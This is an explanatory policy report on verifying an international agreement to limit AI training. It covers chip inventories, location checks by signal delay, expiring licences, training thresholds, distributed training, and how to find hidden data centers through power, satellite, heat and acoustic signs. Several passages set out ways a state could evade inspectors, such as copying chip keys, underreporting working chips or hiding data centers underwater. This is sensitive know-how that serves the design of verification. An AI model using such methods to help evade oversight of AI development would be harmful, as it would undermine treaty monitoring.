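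Fabrication is hard to audit because some chips on every wafer are defective, and a plant could report working chips as defective ones. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on one wafer. If a plant reports that 60 percent of them work when 70 percent do, 10,000 wafers would yield 60,000 undeclared working chips. Inspectors could watch the testing and require the plant to crush its scrap in front of them. They could also check the supply of high-bandwidth memory, since an H100 carries five stacks of it and 60,000 secret chips would need 300,000. The MIRI draft treaty, which Scher co-wrote, would have inspectors monitor the fabrication of memory and processors, and then testing, packaging and assembly.

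Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that every transaction after assembly is an opportunity for smuggling. A chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases and Southeast Asian trade. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving registered chips, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch the move.

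Chips removed for repair could steadily end up in hidden data centers. If 5 percent of the chips at a site with 100,000 failed each year, 5,000 would leave as broken, enough for one of the clusters that worry Scher and Thiergart. The draft treaty therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price.

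The draft deliberately exempts owners of up to 16 H100s from registering them, and governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of such chips. The MIRI researchers don't expect many chips to fall into this category, but a state that quietly bought 300 sets of 16 would have 4,800 unregistered chips.

### Watching the factories and their machines

Inspectors can't know how many chips exist unless they know every factory that makes them. Arms control offers a precedent for watching factories. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

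Chip plants would need closer inspection, because a truckload of AI chips looks much like a truckload of other electronics. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors check how many chips a plant makes, or that it makes only approved designs. It also proposes watching for construction of new plants, and using satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that a closed plant stays closed. Under the MIRI draft, a plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

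Chip-making equipment matters because a state with the right machines could build an unmonitored plant. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes creating a register of the components considered critical for making advanced chips, then tracing the movement of tools and parts. EUV machines are good candidates for tracking because each is about the size of a bus and one company makes them all. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally sell each other chips, but selling chip-making equipment would require the consensus of the executive council. The researchers' reason is that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built a chip industry and then left the agreement could keep producing chips for much longer.

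Tracking EUV machines alone would not be enough, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made AI chips for Huawei with older lithography machines, which are far more common. Inspectors at a known factory could also count its chips correctly but record the wrong owner. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

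### Checking location by signal delay

Between physical counts, chips could report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometers from the server. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. This makes the method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, concluded that a software-only version was feasible and fairly cheap, and would work better alongside a central chip registry. Developers have since demonstrated the method on H100s, according to *The AI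 Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared signal-delay checks with GPS, several kinds of inspection and inventory software. They judged that only signal-delay checks and physical inspections were secure and accurate enough for enforcing export controls. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. They still see a role for inspections in following up on suspicious results.

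The United States may soon require some chips to be tracked. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November for its annual defense bill, would require that, within a year of the law's passage, chips sent abroad have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Signal-delay checks are one option, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits could be enough. An industry association to which Nvidia belongs called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. The act would not create a worldwide register, because it does not cover chips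 that stay in the United States.

Enforcing export controls mainly requires knowing which country a chip is in, but verifying an AI agreement also requires knowing which building. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defending the act against privacy concerns, stresses that the checks would confirm only a chip's approximate region. That reassures owners but is a serious weakness for treaty inspectors. If a state moved chips from a declared site to a hidden hall 20 kilometers away, their replies to a location check might take only 0.2 milliseconds longer, which ordinary network delays could easily mask. Inspectors might get around this by putting a trusted server inside each declared data center and requiring very fast replies.

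Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little unless we know who controls it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company, or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone, but under an AI agreement inspectors would also check what the chips were doing.

A determined state could attack the method more directly by copying a chip's identity. A chip proves its identity by signing its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can load it into another device, which then sends replies from the declared site while the real chip runs elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from doing this. They estimated that location checks suitable for an international agreement would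 take two to four years to develop.

### Licenses that expire and boxes that show tampering

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but an operating license could also stop the chip from working. A regulator would issue a digitally signed license for a fixed period or amount of computing, and the chip would shut down when the license ran out. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because staff could bring the next license on a drive. The regulator could refuse to renew the license until the owner showed inspectors where the chip was.

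The licenses would have to be short. If 5,000 H100s disappeared with 30 days left on their licenses, they could still perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is five times the strictest proposed limit on training, 10²⁴ FLOP. The licenses would have to expire within five days to keep the chips below that limit.

Scher and Thiergart think a software update could add licenses to existing chips after one to three years of work, but they consider it very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. New chips could be more secure. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security circuits spread across each chip, each able to block essential functions unless it receives a valid license. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. But they would have no single protective barrier around them, and no design like this has reached a working prototype.

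Sealed enclosures would make it harder to interfere with any of these devices. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-proof one is supposed to prevent interference, for example by destroying the chip. Ansari argues that an agreement needs only tamper evidence, which is the standard the IAEA uses. That is reasonable for chips that inspectors can visit, but tamper evidence is much less useful for a chip that has disappeared, since no inspector will see the broken seal.

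For chips that might disappear, Scher and Thiergart favor a stronger safeguard, a box that holds the AI chip and a small secure processor to monitor it, and that destroys the chip if opened. They estimate that developing the boxes would take one to two years, and that making them and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. But inspectors can fit boxes only to chips they have already found.

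### How complete the count would have to be

Scher and Thiergart don't put a number on "nearly all" chips, but the limit on training implies one. Suppose, as a worst case, that one state holds every unaccounted-for chip and runs them together for a year. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in that time. The missing chips can't break the limit if

unaccounted-for chips < training limit ÷ (1.26 × 10²²).

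| Limit on training | H100s that would reach it in a year | As a share of 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 80 | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 800 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 80,000 | 0.4% |

Under the highest limit, inspectors could lose track of at most one chip in 250, and with a good inventory they might manage that. Under the lowest, they could miss only one in 250,000. No inventory is likely to be that complete, so inspectors enforcing a strict limit would still have to search for hidden chips. The worst case assumes that one owner holds all the missing chips, when they are probably spread among several. But newer chips are faster than H100s, so it would take fewer of them to exceed the limit.

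Even at a high limit, inspectors would need to know how many chips factories made before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only at the start. Under the MIRI draft, the search would begin with several years of sales records from chip and server makers, assuming that even secret government programs probably bought through traceable channels. Registering the smallest covered clusters is expected to take two years under the draft. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that finding existing chips is probably less reliable than controlling new ones. This problem should shrink as old chips wear out, if nobody secretly replaces them.

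Secret factories seem the least urgent worry. Koopmanschap and Barten believe nobody could build a hidden plant for the most advanced chips today. They expect it to become possible if much less computing is needed, but think such a plant would still be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. Scher and Thiergart worry that, in the longer term, superintelligent AI might invent a way to make advanced chips without the present supply chain.

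The definition of an AI chip is less secure. Scher and Thiergart take theirs from American export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centers. American officials have already had to revise those rules. Designers could make chips that fall just below an agreement's threshold, or a developer might learn to train models on thousands of gaming chips. Scher and Thiergart say that pooling gaming chips would cause major problems for verification, though they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone who tried it.

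The register also depends on identifiers that are hard to fake, which Scher and Thiergart estimate would take one to three years to develop. A correctly identified chip can still be used to train a forbidden model, so the argument also depends on close monitoring of declared sites. If any work were hidden at those sites, fewer missing chips could be tolerated than the table shows.

Each side would also have to trust the other's figures. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China would report the output of its own factories, and the United States would have easier access than China to Nvidia's sales records. International inspectors would need access to both, and Scher and Thiergart would still use national intelligence to look for secret projects.

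Even an incomplete inventory could help those searches, because inspectors could question whoever the register lists as the last holder of the missing chips.

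## How small and scattered a violation can be and still matter

How thorough inspectors have to be depends on the smallest violation that matters, whether they are counting chips, searching for buildings or watching declared sites. If training runs were limited to 10²⁷ FLOP, losing track of 1,000 H100s would hardly matter, because those chips would need about 80 years to reach the limit. They could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Proposals differ widely on how small a violation matters, and that size shrinks as training methods improve.

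### Thousands of chips, or more than sixteen

Baker and colleagues focus on work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. They leave out smaller uses partly because checking them would mean intruding on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, since sampling and rough measurements can't easily distinguish a small violation from ordinary error. Their definition moves with the most advanced developers instead of being tied to today's leading chips, which may eventually be no faster than consumer hardware. But as chips and training methods improve, a developer who stays just below the threshold can train a better model every year.

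*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI researchers, sets low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The draft agreement bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models using more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners must register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw roughly 22 kilowatts with cooling, about as much as 20 American homes.

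The researchers chose 16 chips because ordinary people would almost never exceed that number, and a forbidden run on a single unregistered cluster of that size would be impractically slow. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would need only six months to reach 10²³, so the rule gives much weaker protection against further training of existing models.

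The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also below what some developers have already used. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much. As a precedent, the researchers cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Unlike the scrapped ships, though, models trained before an agreement would still exist, and the draft would let people go on using them.

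### Why a fixed limit ages

Each year, developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. They find better training methods and prepare their data more carefully. They can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities for 3 percent of the computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then

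computing needed after *t* years = computing needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Estimates of *g* differ widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four of them and got about 2.5, though that figure relies mainly on the computing needed to run models, not to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 for training. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 50. The median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is also about 10, but individual results run from 2 to 400, and the researchers call their method quite unreliable.

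The highest central estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, and projects a factor of about 20 for the following year. This is the most relevant measure for a state that wants to catch up in secret and doesn't need to be first.

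*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 used roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could train an equally capable model without exceeding two of the proposed limits. The first row uses an assumption from Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) about progress under an agreement that restricts research as well as training.

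| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Rahman, with research restricted) | 8 years | 14 years |
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli) | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 18 months | 2½ years |
| 20 times (MIRI) | 14 months | 23 months |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore hold back today's most advanced abilities for between two and fourteen years. Much of that difference depends on whether the agreement also slows research, which inspectors would find harder to check than computing.

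Small training runs may benefit less from algorithmic progress than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. However, the experiments were very small, and the researchers extrapolated from them to runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI credits much of the recent progress to better data, which a small secret project could use too.

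Governments would have to keep revising the limit, up or down depending on its purpose. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to pick out the most advanced models for extra obligations. Ansari points out that this threshold is fixed while the computing used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, and some researchers want to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to go down. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

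Slowing progress has a side effect that favors patient violators. Today a very long training run makes little sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (*h* + *s* + *i*),

where *h*, *s* and *i* are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates the answer is about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement it would be about two years, and a violator who can wait that long needs less than a fifth as many chips. But the project would also have to stay secret for five times as long.

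### Training in many places at once

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. Each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model should change. All the groups then average their results before starting the next step. In a data center, a step can take less than a second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, estimate that each exchange would take tens of minutes over a home internet connection, leaving the chips idle most of the time.

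Distributed training reduces communication between sites by having each one train its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of what has changed. The copies drift apart in the meantime, so the sites need more total computing to produce an equally good model.

The largest published run using these methods that Rahman found was *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Participants trained it over ordinary internet links in return for rewards, and could join or leave as they liked. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what the MIRI draft would allow and about one six-hundredth of the largest centralized runs. In July 2026 Avraham and colleagues reported a smaller run that relied mainly on consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters,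 at 63 percent of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. That run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, estimated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each piece of text.

These runs show what loosely organized contributors can do, and a government could assemble much more equipment. But the runs don't show that anyone can train the most advanced models this way. Developers may also link large data centers simply because no single power grid can supply enough electricity. One design that Rahman cites would link 23 of them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber and draw 10 gigawatts, so it would be hard to hide.

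Scattering a run over small sites is the greater worry. Rahman, who works at MIRI, modeled such runs and found that they could exceed existing and proposed thresholds with hardware that costs from under $2 million to several billion dollars, depending on scale.

Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The main estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters, which Rahman extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good text, which for the largest runs means more than anyone has collected from the open web. Even with that much text, the largest simulated run would only produce a model as good as one trained at a single site with about a fifth of the computing. Distributed training is therefore a more immediate problem for an agreement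 with a low limit, since the largest public distributed run is already within about a factor of two of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What might expose a scattered run

Rahman recommends four countermeasures in particular and rates how well each would work if governments adopted it.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
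| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

The memory threshold is the newest of these. Chips have to hold a model in memory while they train it, and some have a lot of memory relative to their speed. The MIRI draft originally measured clusters only by speed, which left some with unusually large memories unregistered. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman announced a change to the draft that also requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An ordinary eight-chip server has half that, so the change would affect few small users.

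The April announcement estimated that the change would nearly double the cost of evading the agreement. Rahman's later paper puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A state could afford either increase. The paper also estimates that a violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because each one needs equipment, maintenance and people who might talk.

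A chip registry helps because a scattered run wastes computing, so it needs more chips than the same run in one building and leaves more of them unaccounted for. However, most chips already in use lack the features needed for secure location checks, and Rahman expects this weakness to last as long as those chips remain useful.

Rahman's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Such a program could easily reach a technician at a private company but could do much less for someone in another government's secret project, which explains whistleblowing's low rating against states.

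Inspectors who enter one site may find evidence that leads them to the others. But if each site is below the registration threshold, finding one may prove little, since owning a few chips is legal and inspectors would have to show that the chips were used in a larger run.

None of the four measures gets a high rating against a state. Rahman argues that, combined with ordinary intelligence work, they would make scattered training detectable again. That is plausible, because each measure that forces a violator to use more sites gives informants and inspectors more to find. But the ratings are one researcher's judgments, and Rahman did not simulate the measures in combination.

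### After the training is finished

A violation can also shrink abruptly once a model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte, the capacity of a cheap portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If inspectors find a hidden data center a week after its training run ended, they can seize the chips and punish the state, but they may not be able to recover the model.

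Barnett, also at MIRI, concludes that an agreement has to prevent dangerous models from being trained, because otherwise inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them. Baker and colleagues recognize the same gap in their own proposal, since an advanced model may be dangerous even when people use it on a small scale.

Barnett ranks efficiency improvements as almost impossible to reverse and advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse. Governments could respond with a memory threshold, then with a lower limit on unregistered clusters, but each reduction would bring more owners under inspection. They could also restrict research. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell when it will be too late. This advice matters most to governments that want the option of a complete halt. Barnett says the measures would be less useful to governments willing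 to accept much less certainty.

### What this means for monitoring, searching and counting

If only very large violations matter, all three approaches can tolerate mistakes. Suppose that inspectors at a declared site with 100,000 H100s can't account for 6 percent of the computing. The operator would need about 13 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP with that share. A hidden site that could finish such a run within a year would draw around 100 megawatts, so inspectors could limit their search to facilities of about that size. A chip inventory could miss tens of thousands of chips without missing enough for a violation. It would then be reasonable to spend most of the budget on closely monitoring declared sites.

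Scattering chips weakens search much more than it weakens an inventory. A state that divides 80,000 chips among thousands of places leaves no large building to find, but all 80,000 are still missing from the accounts. Close monitoring of declared sites also remains useful, since a state may try to take the chips from them or use them for part of the work. If advanced training still needs many chips but no longer needs them in one place, the case for tracking chips becomes the strongest of the three methods.

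If a violation also requires little computing in total, that advantage disappears, because even a very good inventory would miss enough chips to commit one. Search would depend almost entirely on informants and intelligence. At declared sites, inspectors could still rely on turning chips off, but not on rough estimates of what running chips had done. In the extreme case that Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and no way of dividing an inspection budget would make a limit on computing enforceable.

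## Whether a hidden data center can be found

Inspectors who have a right to search, or who know that 5,000 chips are missing, still need to find the site. They might locate it through satellite images, electricity records, suppliers, banks, intercepted messages or someone who has worked there. Most physical signs of a data center, such as heat and a heavy power supply, also occur at ordinary factories. Inspectors will therefore notice a hidden site only if it is large for its surroundings or if someone reveals it.

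### How much power a hidden site would need

A data center with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, and one with 5,000 draws about 7. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 megawatts for the larger data center and suggests that denser hardware could raise that to 200.

Industrial sites routinely use that much power. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts around the clock. A steel mill that melts a million tonnes of scrap a year in electric furnaces averages nearly 60 megawatts. In most places a new 140-megawatt load would be conspicuous, but it is less than a fifth of what the smelter uses. Seven megawatts is ordinary for a medium-sized factory or a large hospital.

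Newer chips do the same work with less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts for a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips. The table adds 20 percent to these power figures for cooling and other losses. The row for Nvidia's GB200 servers is calculated from the chips' rated power and speed.

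| Equipment | Whole-site power per H100-equivalent | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 5,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 140 MW | 7 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.4 kW | 143 MW | 7 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.0 kW | 100 MW | 5 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.5 kW | 52 MW | 2.6 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 2.5 kW | 250 MW | 13 MW |

Omaha does no better than the H100 today because Google still runs older chips there. The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips matters more for verification. A state that had stockpiled recent Nvidia chips could do the same hidden computing with less than half the electricity that Huawei's chips would need. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which halves the power needed for the same computing roughly every 18 months.

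### What satellites see during construction

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used two example sites to examine what such images reveal about data centers that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

One was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun. A free image taken the day before, with ten-meter pixels, showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. A sharper image from May had already shown two fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced anything. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna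 may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study, but the images were a good check on its account.

The other site was Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Images showed three electrical substations. The local utility had published the planned capacity of one, 150 megawatts, and the analyst inferred that another of similar size would supply about as much. A later announcement from the utility roughly confirmed this. Epoch AI estimated the whole site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, based on its cooling equipment, and the published figure was 300. Photographs from an airplane also showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI's permits were for 15.

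In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images alone would identify even a very large data center at an unknown location, because the buildings can look too generic. Smaller data centers may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Satellite images can't show the chips under a roof, though images of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

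Epoch AI has come closer to searching for data centers, though its researchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement or a permit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of the county and recognized the buildings. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

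The research group Epoch AI has located a large share of the world's AI computing using mostly public sources and commercial images. Its database, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46 percent, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

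But the owners were not trying to hide. They issued press releases and applied for permits, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Its method of estimating a site's size also depends on visible cooling equipment:

power for computing ≈ cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other heat.

The seven cooling towers at one of Google's buildings in Omaha implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook another type of cooler for cooling towers and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside, which are the most recognizable feature of a data center. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but it shows that a data center may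 lack obvious fans even when its owner isn't trying to hide it.

A state trying to hide a data center could also leave out the backup generators and accept an occasional power cut, or install the chips in a factory that already has a substation. Five thousand H100s fill about 160 racks, which take up roughly the area of two tennis courts, including aisles. Satellites might detect the digging for a new underground hall, as they did at Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, but an old mine would need much less excavation.

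Searching a whole country with sharp images would also be expensive. At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the Federation of American Scientists' range, one set of images of China would cost about $144 million. Governments have their own satellites, and analysts could first use the free, blurrier images to find new construction. People or software would still have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, and automatic detection is still mostly conceptual, according to the study.

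Radar satellites send out their own microwaves, which pass through cloud, so they can show new buildings, earthworks and ships at night and in places where clouds often block photographs. A finished data center would be even easier to confuse with a warehouse in a radar image than in a photograph, because radar shows shape and texture but not what is inside.

### Equipment purchases and payments

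A hidden project has to buy its equipment before it can run, so purchases could give the earliest warning. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs records for imports of AI chips and other components that exceed what a country's declared data centers need. They cite Blue Lantern, an American program that checks buyers of exported defense equipment before and after the sale.

Chips are the most revealing purchase. Transformers, chillers and generators also go to hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers. Networking equipment is more distinctive because AI clusters need many switches. One design cited by Teague and colleagues uses 292 switches for 8,192 AI chips. At that ratio, a 5,000-chip cluster would need about 180. But cloud companies buy similar switches for other work, and equipment that a country makes for itself leaves no customs record. This is a serious gap in monitoring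 China, which manufactures nearly everything a data center needs, including AI chips. Suppliers' records could fill part of the gap if the agreement gave inspectors access to them.

Monitoring payments has similar limits. American banks have to report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues describe one such report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Banks could similarly flag large purchases of AI hardware. This would work best against private companies and front companies buying chips abroad, but a government could pay a domestic supplier from a secret military budget through a bank it owns. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement, though they note that forging accounts is riskier when an accountant might report it.

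### Heat and electricity after the chips are switched on

Satellites can also measure a data center's heat once it is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters that can show when a site's cooling starts up, sometimes weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu sells these images, and its examples concern known sites. Ordinary photographs can also help. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* cites blurred fans on the cooling towers at Horinger in August 2026 as one sign that a building there was operating.

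A thermal image can't show whether heat comes from chips or a furnace. Analysts would have to look for activity that doesn't match a site's stated purpose, such as a supposed foundry that stays equally warm day and night but receives no metal. A state could avoid this by putting the chips inside a working foundry. It could also pump the heat into a river or the sea, which Wasil and colleagues list among the ways to evade detection.

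Electricity records measure consumption directly, so inspectors could use a building's records to estimate the most computing it could do. National totals are too coarse to reveal a hidden site. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, and a 140-megawatt data center running all year would add 1.2 terawatt-hours, or about 0.012 percent. Inspectors would need readings from individual substations, but a state could falsify them, and a foreign government might have to steal them.

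Even genuine readings would be ambiguous, because an aluminum smelter also draws steady power day and night. Comparing the smelter's electricity purchases with its output would be a better test. If it buys enough electricity to make 500,000 tonnes of aluminum a year but ships only 410,000, about 140 megawatts are unaccounted for. The managers could blame old equipment, but inspectors would have a reason to visit.

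Grid records would also miss a site with its own generators, although gas turbines need a fuel supply and have exhaust stacks, which people noticed at Colossus. A data center inside a power station would be harder to spot, because the station's operator could hide the power it used by reporting slightly lower output. Scher and Thiergart also mention naval reactors as a possible power source. The United States has at least 100 of them, each able to produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

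### A data center on the seabed

In the most detailed study of a particular hiding place, Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train an advanced model under water on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether anyone would notice. They imagined 75 to 100 sealed steel pods, each drawing 2 megawatts, spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed at a depth of about 35 meters. Nobody has independently confirmed an underwater pod that large. Microsoft ran a pod with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, but it drew only 240 kilowatts and had no AI chips.

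Power and cooling would be manageable. Existing undersea cables carry far more than 200 megawatts. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a connector or cleaning dust from a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed pod. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

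Once the pods were running, their heat would be hard to detect. The warming of the water is roughly

temperature rise ≈ heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing).

If a 200-megawatt site is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes through ten meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3°C. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a still lake, even a 150-megawatt site would warm the surface by 0.7°C to 2.4°C. The heat is therefore hardest to hide in calm inlets and lakes, where secret construction looks easiest.

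Sound would be a slightly better clue. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The estimate is rough, since their initial calculation gave 3 to 60. In most cases the microphone would have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum. A small robotic submarine with sonar could image the pods clearly, but the state might detect it, so an agreement would need to allow such surveys.

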